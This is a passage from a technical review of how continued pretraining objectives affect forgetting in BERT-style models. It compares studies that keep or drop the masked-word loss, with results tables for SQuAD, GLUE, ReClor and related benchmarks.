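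Removing the MLM loss also made the model worse at the new task. In one test, the model had to complete facts about entities absent from its training, using only their descriptions. The full method ranked the correct entity in its top ten 71.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% without MLM and 19.6% for the original RoBERTa. If there were a simple trade-off between old and new skills, the model trained only on the knowledge graph would have done best. It probably did worse than the full method because completing facts about an unfamiliar entity requires understanding its description, and the model had become worse at understanding text.

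KEPLER is also one of the few methods here whose masked-word prediction was tested directly. On LAMA, a test in which the model fills in a missing word in a factual sentence, the full method scored 24.6 on one set of facts, compared with 24.7 for RoBERTa. On a set about common sense, it scored 18.7, compared with RoBERTa's 19.5. So the model trained with the MLM loss kept nearly all of its original skill at predicting masked words. Wang and colleagues didn't report LAMA scores for the model trained without that loss.

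### Arithmetic

WKLM and KEPLER changed the objective but still trained on text from Wikipedia. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, changed the text as well. Their model, GenBERT, is BERT-base with an added ability to write out its answers. They trained it on a million computer-generated problems such as "largest(13.42, 115.5, 72.76)", along with sums, percentages and date differences. These problems contain almost no ordinary language. The loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, which the model can copy from the problem or generate one token at a time.

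They then fine-tuned the model on SQuAD, to see whether it could still read, and on DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or comparing numbers in a paragraph. The scores are again exact matches:

| Continued pretraining | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 46.1 |
| Arithmetic and MLM | 80.7 | 64.7 |
| Arithmetic only | 78.1 | 63.8 |

Removing the MLM loss from GenBERT's training lowered its score by 2.6 points on ordinary reading and 0.9 on numerical reasoning, as measured by DROP. Nearly all of the 18.6-point gain on DROP came from the arithmetic training. GenBERT also randomly shifts the position numbers of its input during training so that it doesn't learn to do sums only at the start of a text. Removing these shifts from the version without MLM lowered the DROP score by another 2.3 points, more than removing the MLM loss did.

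Geva and colleagues also used different batch sizes and learning rates in the two runs. The run with MLM used a batch size of 800 and a learning rate of 0.00006, while the run without it used 440 and 0.00004. These settings affect how far the weights move, so they could affect forgetting. The starting model's SQuAD score also isn't an exact baseline, because BERT splits numbers into word pieces and GenBERT splits them into digits.

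For the MLM loss, the team used whole Wikipedia pages whose titles contained words such as "war", "season" or "economy", plus any paragraph from the other pages that had at least 15 numbers. They also split all the numbers into digits, as in the arithmetic problems. So besides any protection it gave against forgetting, this loss trained the model to read numbers in prose, which is what DROP tests. This makes it hard to know how much of the 0.9-point difference on DROP is due to forgetting.

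After the arithmetic stage, Geva and colleagues trained GenBERT on 2.5 million generated passages with questions about them, again with the MLM loss. It then scored 81.3 on SQuAD and 68.8 on DROP, so a model can undergo extensive training on synthetic data without losing reading comprehension. They tested removing the MLM loss only in the arithmetic stage. Removing it in the passage stage might have done less harm, because the passages, though stilted, are written in English sentences rather than bare sums.

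All three of these studies trained every weight of a 12-layer encoder. APOLLO trained only the top two of 24 layers, and its objective still required the model to predict hidden words. The losses of 3 to 9 points are therefore good evidence against dropping MLM when the new objective is very different and every weight can change, but they are weak evidence about what happened in APOLLO.

### Comparing whole sentences

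With sentence embeddings, the MLM loss has a visible cost. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence, which search engines and similar systems use to find text with a related meaning. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to produce better ones by running each sentence through the encoder twice. Dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, makes the two vectors slightly different. The model then has to match each vector with its twin among the other sentences in the batch:

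$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(h_i, h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i^+$ are the two vectors for sentence $i$, $N$ is the number of sentences in the batch, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The temperature $\tau$, which the team set to 0.05, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. A supervised version of the method replaces the two copies of the same sentence with a pair of sentences in which people have labelled one as following from the other.

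Gao and colleagues included an optional MLM loss to keep the model from forgetting what it knew about individual words. They varied its weight $\lambda$ and tested the model on similarity and transfer. For similarity, they compared the model's ranking of sentence pairs with human ratings from the STS-B dataset. For transfer, they trained a simple classifier on the sentence vectors for each of seven tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The encoder stayed frozen in both tests, so further training could not restore anything it had lost.

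| Weight of the MLM loss | Similarity (STS-B) | Transfer, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.01 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| 0.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| 1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |

A small amount of MLM slightly improved transfer, but the benefit was gone at a weight of 1, and MLM lowered the similarity score at every setting. In the main transfer results, which used a weight of 0.1, MLM raised the average for all six combinations of encoder and method, with gains from 0.35 points for supervised BERT-base to 2.06 for unsupervised RoBERTa-base.

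The MLM loss seems to have helped mainly by giving the encoder additional useful training, rather than by preventing forgetting. Before this training, BERT's sentence vectors averaged 84.7 on the transfer tasks. Unsupervised SimCSE raised the average to 85.8 without the MLM loss and 86.6 with it. By the formula at the start of this section, the model trained without MLM had forgotten nothing on average. Accuracy did fall on one of the seven tasks, classifying questions by type, from 91.4% to 89.8% without the MLM loss and to 87.0% with it.

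The training was also short, at about 15,600 updates (a million sentences in batches of 64), compared with roughly a million for WKLM. Gao and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on the STS-B development set, which also limits how much a long run could damage the similarity scores. A model has less time to forget in a short run, so we can't tell from SimCSE whether a contrastive objective would be harmless over a million updates.

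### A separate network for the old loss

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *InfoCSE*, attribute the drop in similarity scores to the MLM loss changing the encoder too much and disturbing the contrastive training. They therefore moved masked-word prediction into an auxiliary network, which predicts the hidden words in a sentence from the remaining words and the encoder's vector for the complete sentence.

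The auxiliary network is deliberately weak. Six frozen layers process the masked text, and only two further layers can learn to combine the result with the sentence vector, so the network depends on that vector for much of its information. The MLM loss can change the encoder only through the sentence vector, which should keep the changes small while training the encoder to put more information about the sentence into the vector. After training, the team discards the auxiliary network.

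On the STS-B development set, unsupervised InfoCSE scored 85.5 with the MLM loss and 82.5 without it. Averaged over seven similarity tests, InfoCSE beat SimCSE by 78.9 to 76.3. On the transfer tasks, it matched SimCSE with an ordinary MLM loss, at 86.6. So InfoCSE gets the transfer benefit of an MLM loss without lowering similarity scores, at least in its unsupervised version. However, the drop that Gao and colleagues measured was from 86.2, the score of their supervised model. Wu and colleagues did not try a supervised version of InfoCSE, so they haven't shown that their design fixes the drop for supervised models.

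Some of the 3-point gain came from training done before the contrastive stage, rather than from keeping an MLM loss during it. The team first trained BERT and the auxiliary network together on masked words for eight passes through Wikipedia and a collection of books. When they skipped this preparation, the score was 83.7. The score without MLM is the same as the one they report for ordinary SimCSE, which had no such preparation. If that is the right baseline, the auxiliary loss alone added about 1.3 points, and the other 1.8 depended on the preparatory training.

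The score was also sensitive to the weight of the MLM loss. The best value was 0.00001, and at 0.01 the score fell to 76.2, well below that of the model with no MLM loss. The very different scales of the two losses help explain this. Suppose a sentence's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to its twin and 0.3 to each of 63 others. At a temperature of 0.05, the contrastive loss is about 0.0004, while the MLM loss in the example of the bus and the bridge was 1.5. Even with a weight of 0.01, that MLM loss would be nearly 40 times as large as the contrastive one. Loss values aren't the same as gradients, but the example shows why a weight that works for one objective may be far too high for another.

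InfoCSE only loosely retains the old objective, because the encoder no longer predicts masked words itself and the training doesn't test whether it still could. Wu and colleagues found that masked-word prediction can help shape a sentence vector, which is a good reason to use it, but a different reason from preventing forgetting.

### Precautions, and what fine-tuning hides

Other teams kept the old objective as a precaution, as MERIt did. Yoran, Talmor and Berant (2021), in *Turning Tables*, taught reasoning skills to T5, a model that reads a text and writes an answer, using 4.8 million questions generated from Wikipedia tables. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, they gave each batch a 50% chance of coming from T5's original task of filling in missing stretches of text. They cite GenBERT as one precedent. GenBERT's results support keeping the old loss when the new data is artificial, but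 they don't show that the old task needs half the batches. Giving it half doubles the number of batches needed to get through a given set of new questions.

Qin, Lin and colleagues (2020) likewise added an MLM loss in *ERICA* to avoid forgetting. Their two new objectives train an encoder to recognise which entities in a document are related and which pairs of entities have the same relation. In their main ablation, they removed one or both of these objectives but always kept MLM. Training on MLM alone changed BERT's scores on three tests by at most 0.5 points, while the full method raised them by 2.0 to 5.0. This is good evidence that the new objectives, rather than extra MLM training, produced the gains, but it doesn't show whether the model would have forgotten anything without MLM.

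ERICA is more useful here for a comparison that has nothing to do with removing MLM. Qin and colleagues also trained BERT with an earlier method, MTB, which learns relations from single sentences. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on all of the SQuAD training data, and separately on a tenth of it. The scores are F1:

| Continued pretraining | All of SQuAD | A tenth of SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
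| None (BERT) | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| MTB | 87.1 | 63.5 |
| ERICA | 88.9 | 81.8 |

MTB seems to have lowered BERT's score by 1.8 points when fine-tuning used all the data, and by 16.2 points when it used a tenth of the data. Both fine-tuning runs started from the same encoder, so the larger training set must have repaired or hidden most of the damage.

WKLM and GenBERT each lost about 3 points on SQuAD without MLM, but both had plenty of SQuAD questions to learn from. The loss might have been several times larger with fewer questions, or on a direct probe. A developer with a large labelled dataset could reasonably expect dropping MLM to lower scores by about 3 points, but one with a few hundred examples could not. For the same reason, APOLLO's GLUE scores could have stayed steady despite a loss.

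Fine-tuning itself may need an MLM loss when labelled examples are very scarce. Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze added a small one in pattern-exploiting training, a 2020 method that turns classification into filling in a masked word. They found the loss extremely valuable with only ten labelled examples. With more examples it helped less and sometimes lowered the score.

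## When the new objective is itself masked-word prediction

APOLLO's selective masking trains the model to predict hidden words, unlike the new objectives in the removal experiments. If any new objective is close enough to the original to make a separate MLM loss unnecessary, it should be this one.

MERIt and APOLLO both continue training RoBERTa-Large on Wikipedia text to improve its logical reasoning, and both use ReClor and LogiQA as their main tests, but only MERIt keeps the MLM loss.

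### MERIt: finding the sentence that fits

MERIt trains the model to pick the sentence that fits a passage. A program searches a Wikipedia article for two names that appear together in one sentence and are also linked indirectly through other sentences. Suppose an article states that Anna Berg directed *Harbour*, that Peter Holm starred in *Harbour*, and that Berg cast Holm after seeing him on stage. The first two sentences become the context and the third becomes the right answer. To make a wrong answer, the program takes another sentence, such as "Maria Lund sued Erik Dahl", and replaces the names to get "Anna Berg sued Peter Holm". Every option mentions the right people, so the model can't find the answer by matching names.

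The model might still recognise the right answer because it already knows about the film. In some examples, the program therefore replaces names throughout with names from other articles, so the right answer is as untrue as the wrong ones. The link to logic is loose, since directing a film and starring in it don't imply anything about how the casting happened. *MERIt* assumes only that the answer follows from the context or at least doesn't contradict it.

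The training loss has three parts with equal weights:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{context}} + L_{\text{MLM}}$$

The first two are contrastive losses like SimCSE's. $L_{\text{answer}}$ trains the model to pick the right answer to a context from several candidates, and $L_{\text{context}}$ trains it to pick the right context for an answer. If the model scores the right answer 2 and each of three wrong answers 0, $L_{\text{answer}}$ is $-\log(e^2/(e^2+3))$, or 0.34. Neither loss requires the model to predict words, so the team added the MLM loss to prevent forgetting.

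It never tested that choice. Its ablations removed the name replacement, each contrastive loss in turn, and the method of linking sentences through shared names, but always kept MLM. The risk of forgetting may have been small anyway. RoBERTa trained for only 500 updates on batches of 4,096 examples, and a version stopped after 100 updates did about as well on ReClor.

One result hints that longer training may have damaged the encoder even with the MLM loss. The team froze the encoder and trained only a linear layer on top of it to answer ReClor questions, so fine-tuning could do little to repair any damage. Test accuracy was 35.7% for the original RoBERTa, 38.1% after 100 updates of MERIt training, and 35.2% after 500. But validation accuracy rose over the same period, from 37.5% to 39.0%, and a 2.9-point fall on 1,000 test questions could easily be chance. With ordinary fine-tuning, MERIt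 also scored higher than RoBERTa on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues (85.5% versus 84.2%). The team reports no test of whether the model could still predict masked words.

### APOLLO: hiding the words that carry the reasoning

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate selective masking with a sentence about the climate. Its first part is "Earth's temperature would drop down if it were frozen entirely", and its second part gives the reason: "because it would be more reflective". They show two ways of hiding four words:

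| Masking | Hidden words |
|---|---|
| Random | Earth's, would, down, more |
| Selective | drop, frozen, because, more |

The model can predict "would" almost from grammar alone. "More" is harder because "less" would be equally grammatical, so the model has to connect ice, reflected sunlight and cooling to choose between them. However, "more" appears in both rows, so ordinary MLM also trains the model on words like this, but less often.

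The training program uses spaCy, a tool that labels each word with its part of speech, to determine which words it may hide. It can hide words with any of seven labels, including three overlapping ones for conjunctions. It can't hide auxiliary verbs such as "would" and "were", which have a separate label. It also can't hide nouns or pronouns, so the model never has to predict "Earth", "temperature" or "it".

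The classifier that decides between entailment and contradiction receives the same masked sentence. Keywords such as "therefore" and "hence" count as entailment, while "but" and "although" count as contradiction. If the keyword is masked, the model must infer the relation from the rest of the sentence.

These labels are rough. "Still" counts as a contradiction even in "I am still waiting for the call", an example Sanyal and colleagues themselves give. "Because" isn't on their published list of keywords, so their filter would have rejected the sentence about the climate.

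The total loss is simply the sum of the two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{selective}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

Sanyal and colleagues left out ordinary MLM because selective masking is, in their words, "quite close to the standard MLM objective in format". On the two logic exams, APOLLO clearly improved on RoBERTa. The scores are test accuracy in percent:

| Model | ReClor | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 55.6 | 35.3 |
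| MERIt, average of five runs | 59.6 | 38.9 |
| MERIt, best run | 60.7 | 41.5 |
| APOLLO | 58.2 | 42.1 |

Sanyal and colleagues compare APOLLO with MERIt's best runs. On LogiQA, APOLLO beats MERIt's best run by only 4 of 651 questions, but its average by 3.2 points. On ReClor, MERIt is ahead in both comparisons. APOLLO therefore learned the new skill about as well as MERIt, with much simpler data preparation.

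The evidence about forgetting is APOLLO's GLUE average of 89.3, against 88.9 for RoBERTa. Nearly all of that gain comes from RTE and MRPC, two of the smallest of the eight tasks, which rose by 1.5 and 1.3 points. The other six changed by 0.02 points on average, and the largest fall was 0.5. Sanyal and colleagues also took RoBERTa's scores from its original paper instead of fine-tuning it again under their own settings. The safest reading is that GLUE performance didn't change measurably, which is still a good result for a developer.

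### What else could explain the steady scores

MERIt and APOLLO differ in much more than the MLM loss:

| | MERIt | APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| New objective | Two contrastive losses | Selective masking and a classifier |
| MLM loss | Kept | Left out |
| Text | Wikipedia, with some names and relations changed | Unaltered Wikipedia sentences |
| Updates, at 4,096 examples each | 500 | About 13,400 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00007 or lower |
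| Layers trained | All 24 | Top 2 |

APOLLO's training was about 27 times as long, which should have made forgetting more likely, so this counts in favour of its objective. But the lower learning rate and the frozen layers also limit forgetting, which weakens that evidence. Only the top two layers were trained, and they hold about 25 million of RoBERTa-Large's 355 million weights, so 93% of the model could not change during continued pretraining.

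Sanyal and colleagues varied the number of trainable layers from 1 to 24, but they report only the effect on ReClor and LogiQA. The average score peaked at two layers, declined as they trained more, and recovered when they trained the whole model. They suggest that the lower layers mostly hold grammatical information and so gain less from training on logic. Forgetting could also explain the decline. GLUE scores for the 24-layer version would have helped separate these explanations and tested the claim about MLM under harder conditions.

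Another set of experiments comes closer to the point, but still misses it. Sanyal and colleagues compared ordinary and selective masking on two sets of Wikipedia sentences, one random and one chosen by keyword. The scores are accuracy on the validation questions:

| Continued pretraining | ReClor | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary MLM, random sentences | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| Selective masking, random sentences | 63.8 | 36.4 |
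| Ordinary MLM, keyword sentences | 64.8 | 36.6 |
| Selective masking, keyword sentences | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| Selective masking and classifier, keyword sentences | 67.2 | 41.6 |

Each row uses either ordinary MLM or selective masking. No row adds ordinary MLM to the full method, so the table can't show that adding it is unnecessary. The paper also doesn't report GLUE scores for any of these variants, so the table measures how well the models learned to reason, not what they forgot.

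Continued training with ordinary MLM doesn't look especially safe either. After training on random sentences, the model scored 2.4 points below the original RoBERTa on ReClor, even though RoBERTa had been pretrained with the same objective on similar text. This is weak evidence of harm, because the gap is only 12 of 500 questions and the original model's score comes from the MERIt paper.

The experiments suggest a different reason for leaving out ordinary MLM. When Sanyal and colleagues allowed nouns and pronouns to be masked too, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.0% on ReClor and from 41.5% to 39.0% on LogiQA. They think predicting a noun depends more on knowledge of the world than on logic. If so, an MLM loss would use some of the training to predict words that don't help with the new skill, and a developer might reasonably accept a little forgetting to avoid that.

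### Selective masking as the retained loss

Unlike masked-word prediction, APOLLO's classifier assigns one of two labels to a whole sentence, much as WKLM's detector gives a yes or no for each name. If we treat the classifier as the new objective, selective masking looks like the loss the team kept alongside it to preserve the model's language skills. In that case, APOLLO restricted the MLM loss to certain parts of speech rather than dropping it.

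The difference between the two is small, because WKLM's retained MLM loss was also selective. It never covered words inside names, yet it was enough to prevent the drop in SQuAD scores that Xiong and colleagues saw when they removed it. This is better evidence than APOLLO's that a partial masked-word loss can be enough, because WKLM had no frozen layers and was also tested without the loss. But WKLM could still mask ordinary nouns such as "bridge", and its detector trained the model separately on names, while APOLLO's objective includes neither.

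Training APOLLO with the classifier alone, then checking its GLUE scores, would show whether selective masking helped prevent forgetting. Sanyal and colleagues don't report such a run. They did add the classifier to selective masking, which raised ReClor accuracy by 1.8 points.

The APOLLO paper also tests its method on DeBERTa-v3, an encoder whose main pretraining task was detecting replaced words rather than predicting hidden ones. Selective masking differs in format from that task, so the argument for leaving out the old loss doesn't apply. DeBERTa-v3's scores still rose, from 71.0% to 72.8% on ReClor and from 40.1% to 44.4% on LogiQA. However, the GLUE comparison covers only the RoBERTa version. A steady GLUE average for DeBERTa-v3 would have suggested that something other than similar format was preventing forgetting.

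Comparing the MLM loss before and after APOLLO's training, separately for verbs and nouns, would be a direct test and would take less compute because it needs no new training. Frozen layers don't rule out worse predictions of nouns, because the top two layers can lower the probability of every noun by themselves. If the loss on nouns stayed level, the case for selective masking would be much stronger. If it rose while GLUE scores stayed level, that would show that fine-tuning was hiding some forgetting.

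### The same format on unfamiliar sentences

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* by training BERT on simple deductions, such as "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird. A raven can fly." One version of the training hid 15% of the tokens at random, as in BERT's original training. The other hid only the answer, so the model had to complete "A ___ can fly" with "raven". Both versions learned the task almost perfectly. On the Leap-of-Thought (LoT) dataset, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 98.4% with random masking and 99.7% with answer-only masking.

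To measure forgetting, Yuan and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences on related subjects to which the new deductions didn't apply, and hid one word in each. If BERT has learned to put "raven" where it would once have put "bird", for example, it should not do so in a sentence about bird species in general. They repeated the experiment with models of three sizes and with a second dataset, built from Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of these sentences that each model completed correctly after training:

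| Model | LoT, random masking | LoT, answer only | Wikidata, random masking | Wikidata, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 25.9 | 11.8 | 58.3 | 35.6 |
| BERT-base | 23.3 | 6.3 | 65.7 | 41.3 |
| BERT-large | 26.7 | 1.5 | 56.6 | 17.0 |

Yuan and colleagues describe BERT-base's 23.3% as forgetting about 77% of what the model knew, which assumes the original BERT completed every sentence correctly. With answer-only masking, the loss would be about 94%. BERT-base lost about a third of the probed knowledge with random masking even on Wikidata, where training took only about 6,200 updates of two examples each.

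The random-masking results are a serious problem for the argument from format, because the model forgot a great deal even though it was trained with its original objective. The text had changed to short template sentences made from databases, including some as odd as "A holly is not music".

The comparison between the columns supports a different part of APOLLO's reasoning. On the same text, random masking preserved more than answer-only masking in all six pairs, and the gap was widest for BERT-large. Random masking trains the model on many kinds of words, while answer-only masking trains it on one position per example, and the answer usually appears in the preceding sentences. So the choice of which words to mask can matter a lot, and a narrower choice seems riskier.

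APOLLO's masking rule is far broader than hiding one answer, and its sentences are natural English, so there is no reason to expect a 94% loss. Yuan and colleagues also chose probe sentences close to the training material, where interference is most likely, so their figures don't estimate how much BERT forgot overall. But unlike APOLLO, their models had no chance to recover through fine-tuning before the test.

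The damage was uneven across individual predictions. For "firefox is a web ___", the original BERT gave "browser" a probability of 91%, which fell to 89% after random-mask training on LoT and to 32% after answer-only training. For "a flea is a parasitic ___", the top prediction changed from "insect" to "substance" with random masking and to "drone" with answer-only masking.

Both versions also became worse at handling negation. When Yuan and colleagues changed the LoT question to something like "A ___ cannot fly", the original BERT gave the now-wrong answer 18.6% of the time, while the trained models gave it at least 98% of the time. They had apparently learned to fill the gap with the expected name regardless of "cannot". Random masking didn't prevent this, even though it kept the original training format.

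### When a less similar objective forgets less

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) found a case where continued MLM caused no less forgetting than training on a task with a completely different output, which is evidence against the idea that similarity of format protects a model. They trained separate copies of BERT-base to rank search results, to answer questions, and to predict masked words in the same kinds of text. They then tested the models' factual knowledge with LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test also used for KEPLER.

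The ranking models forgot the least. With training data of equal size, they lost 35% of the probed knowledge, while the question-answering models lost 53%. The ranking models also retained more knowledge in their final layer than the models that continued training with MLM.

This may be because the MLM models learned more new facts from the training text (26.5%, compared with about 17% for the ranking and question-answering models). Wallat and colleagues argue that a model has limited capacity for facts, so storing new ones displaces old ones. A ranking model only needs to score how relevant a passage is, which may require smaller changes to what it has stored. Damage to the output layer can't easily explain the result, because the team trained a new output layer for every layer of every model before testing it.

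This means the format of an objective is a poor guide to how much a model will forget, though it doesn't make ranking a better auxiliary objective for APOLLO than MLM. The amount of new information in the text matters too, and APOLLO's Wikipedia sentences probably contained little that RoBERTa hadn't already seen.

Another team chose not to rely on format even when it matched exactly. *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models* (2023) trains generative models on pairs of texts in which the same two entities have a direct and an indirect relation, much like MERIt's pairs. The model has to generate each text from the other, one token at a time. That is already the form in which such models make predictions, but the method still adds an ordinary language-modelling loss to reduce forgetting:

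$$L = L_{\text{logic}} + L_{\text{lm}}$$

Half of each batch comes from the logic pairs and half from data close to the model's last stage of training, which is Wikipedia paragraphs for LLaMA models and FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, for FLAN-T5. This guards against a change of content rather than a change of format. The deduction experiments would support this precaution, though half of every batch is a large share to give up if the new text is already familiar to the model.

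### Changing only the masking rule

Yuan and colleagues' deduction sentences were so different from BERT's original training text that the change in text may have caused most of the forgetting. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, removed this problem by continuing to train SpanBERT on its original corpus. SpanBERT is a relative of BERT whose pretraining hides runs of neighbouring words instead of scattered tokens. The team trained it for 8,000 more updates on Wikipedia and books, about 4 billion tokens, under four masking rules that each hid 15% of the tokens.

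The team then fine-tuned the models on SQuAD and on SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with snippets from a search engine. In a harder version of SearchQA, they replaced the names in the answers with random strings of letters throughout the passage, so that the model had to rely on the context. The scores are percentages of exact matches:

| Continued pretraining | SQuAD | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
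| None (SpanBERT) | 86.8 | 73.2 |
| Random tokens | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Whole words | 86.0 | 72.9 |
| Runs of words | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| Names half the time, runs of words otherwise | 86.0 | 73.4 |

All four masking rules lowered the SQuAD score by about a point, including the one closest to SpanBERT's own pretraining. Neither the text nor a switch to a new masking rule can explain the drop. Yan and colleagues suggest two other causes. First, they dropped SpanBERT's second pretraining objective, which was to predict a run of words from the words at its edges. Second, they restarted training at a constant learning rate, which may have moved the weights away from where the original schedule had left them.

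Restarting training could thus by itself lower the score by about one point. This matters for interpreting APOLLO's results, because a small drop despite an added MLM loss isn't necessarily caused by the new objective. If a selective rule does no worse than the original one, as in this table, the rule itself has probably done little harm that fine-tuning can't repair.

On SearchQA with random strings as names, the differences were larger. SpanBERT scored 41.5 before the extra training, 41.6 after whole-word masking and 34.8 after random-token masking. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so the last figure may overstate the damage, but random-token masking still did worst here. SpanBERT learned from masked runs of words, so random-token masking changes its objective and can't be assumed to prevent forgetting just because it is standard MLM.

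Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training*, made a similar comparison with BART, a model that reads a damaged text and writes out the repaired version. They trained it further on Wikipedia for up to 100,000 updates and then fine-tuned it on nine tasks. Three of them are multiple-choice tests. ROPES asks about causes and effects, WIQA about steps in a process, and QuaRTz about how one quantity affects another:

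| Continued pretraining | ROPES | WIQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BART-base) | 46.6 | 71.2 | 62.8 |
| BART's original objective | 43.7 | 73.1 | 63.4 |
| Random words hidden | 44.6 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| One name hidden | 50.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 |

Continuing with the original objective lowered the ROPES score by 2.9 points, while hiding names raised it by 3.9. On WIQA, the original objective did better than hiding names. Whether selective masking appears safer than the original objective therefore depends on which of the two benchmarks a team uses.

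Ye and colleagues suspected that the fall on ROPES was forgetting, because many of its passages come from science textbooks, and Wikipedia is narrower than BART's original training data. To check, they hid 15% of the words in those passages and measured how well BART predicted them. The loss rose as they expected, but only slightly, from 1.97 for the original BART to 2.02 after more training with its own objective. The typical probability that BART gave to a hidden word fell from 13.9% to 13.3%. They don't report the same measurement for the model trained on hidden names, so its better ROPES score may reflect a new skill rather than better retention.

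### What a model remembers about the words it predicts

Hiding names may help because predicting a word gives the model practice at recalling it. Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023), in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, tested this with a small T5 model and 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The model first filled gaps in the passages. It then trained on questions about them, and finally answered other questions about the same passages without being able to see the text:

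| Training on the passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, questions only | 51.2% |
| Random words hidden | 53.5% |
| Names hidden first | 56.1% |
| Common word sequences hidden together | 55.8% |

The last rule hides sequences such as "the united states" as a unit, so that the model can't use "the united" to predict "states". Hiding names improved the score by more than twice as much as random masking. Most of the answers were names, so the test favoured hiding names. It also measured how well the model kept facts it had just been trained on, not how well it kept older knowledge.

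The question training itself caused some forgetting. Scores improved by 26.8% when Wallat and colleagues alternated it with masked-word training on the passages, instead of finishing one before starting the other. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changing important weights, improved them by 23.4%, although it had failed to preserve the facts about invented people. Keeping a masked-word loss beside a very different objective clearly helped here. But that loss was computed on the passages that contained the answers, so the model was trained again on the old data as well as the old objective.

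The results on hidden names suggest that any forgetting in APOLLO would most likely affect names and other nouns, which the model never had to predict. Those words still appeared constantly as context, which may have been enough to preserve the model's knowledge of them.

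## Keeping the objective and changing the text

Developers usually continue an encoder's pretraining on real documents, such as medical papers or court opinions, rather than on template sentences like those in the deduction experiments. If they use ordinary MLM, the format stays the same and only the text changes.

Two teams continued training BERT with its original objective on the same collection of physics abstracts, but they tested for forgetting in very different ways. One found almost no forgetting, while the other found that the model could no longer give most of the facts it had known.

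### Five rounds of physics abstracts

In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) continued training 12-layer versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the abstracts of scientific papers, mostly in physics and materials science. They trained the models in five stages, each with up to 30 passes over 20,000 abstracts from two fields, and used no replay or other protection against forgetting.

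After each stage, the team gave a copy of the model a new output layer and fine-tuned it on tasks that have little to do with physics. One was to classify the sentiment of tweets. The other was QNLI, a GLUE task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The scores are accuracy in percent, after full fine-tuning and after a single pass through the labelled data:

| Model and task | Full, before | Full, after five stages | One pass, before | One pass, after five stages |
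|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tweets | 93.4 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.7 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| BERT, tweets | 93.1 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.4 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 89.3 |

A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so Cossu and colleagues checked whether the training had helped with physics. In a separate run on all ten fields at once, accuracy at sorting unseen abstracts by field rose from 82.6% to 83.5% for BERT and stayed at 82.3% for RoBERTa. These results alone would suggest that the training had barely changed the models.

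Tests with less retraining show more forgetting. When Cossu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top, BERT's QNLI accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.4%. On the ten transfer tasks in SentEval, a benchmark that trains simple classifiers on a model's sentence vectors, the average score fell by 2.5 points for RoBERTa and 2.7 for BERT. They see no clear signs of forgetting in these results, but 19 of the 20 scores fell, which looks like a small, general loss.

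SentEval also has ten tasks that probe what the vectors encode about a sentence. RoBERTa became slightly better at predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, but 5.0 points worse at detecting swapped neighbouring words and 6.2 points worse at detecting an out-of-place noun or verb. Training on physics abstracts may have made its vectors encode less about what ordinary sentences look like.

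### The comparison with images

Cossu and colleagues credit the low forgetting to self-supervised training, in which the right answers come from the data itself and not from human labels. All their language models trained this way, so they turned to image models for a comparison. ResNet101 and ViT had learned to classify labelled photographs. BEiT had learned to predict hidden patches of an image, much as BERT predicts hidden words. Each model continued with its own objective through five stages of wildlife photographs, and the team then tested it on recognising objects:

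| Model | Objective | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after | Classifier only, before | Classifier only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Labels | 94.7 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 22.0 |
| ViT | Labels | 90.6 | 77.4 | 91.9 | 48.3 |
| BEiT | Hidden patches | 90.2 | 86.5 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

ViT and BEiT are both transformers, so the gap between them is good evidence that the objective matters, at least for images. Model size matters too. A 24-layer ViT lost only 5.2 points after fine-tuning, compared with 13.1 for the 12-layer version, although its training was unstable. BEiT's frozen features were also poor at recognising these objects before fine-tuning, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

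The image results also count against the argument from format, because ResNet101 and ViT still forgot a lot when their task format, choosing a label for an image, stayed the same.

For text, the only supervised comparison also uses a different test. When the team trained RoBERTa to classify abstracts from ten fields, two fields at a time, its final accuracy over all ten was about 20%, which means it got only the last two fields right. This test allowed no retraining, so the result can't be compared with the fine-tuned scores.

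### Asking for facts directly

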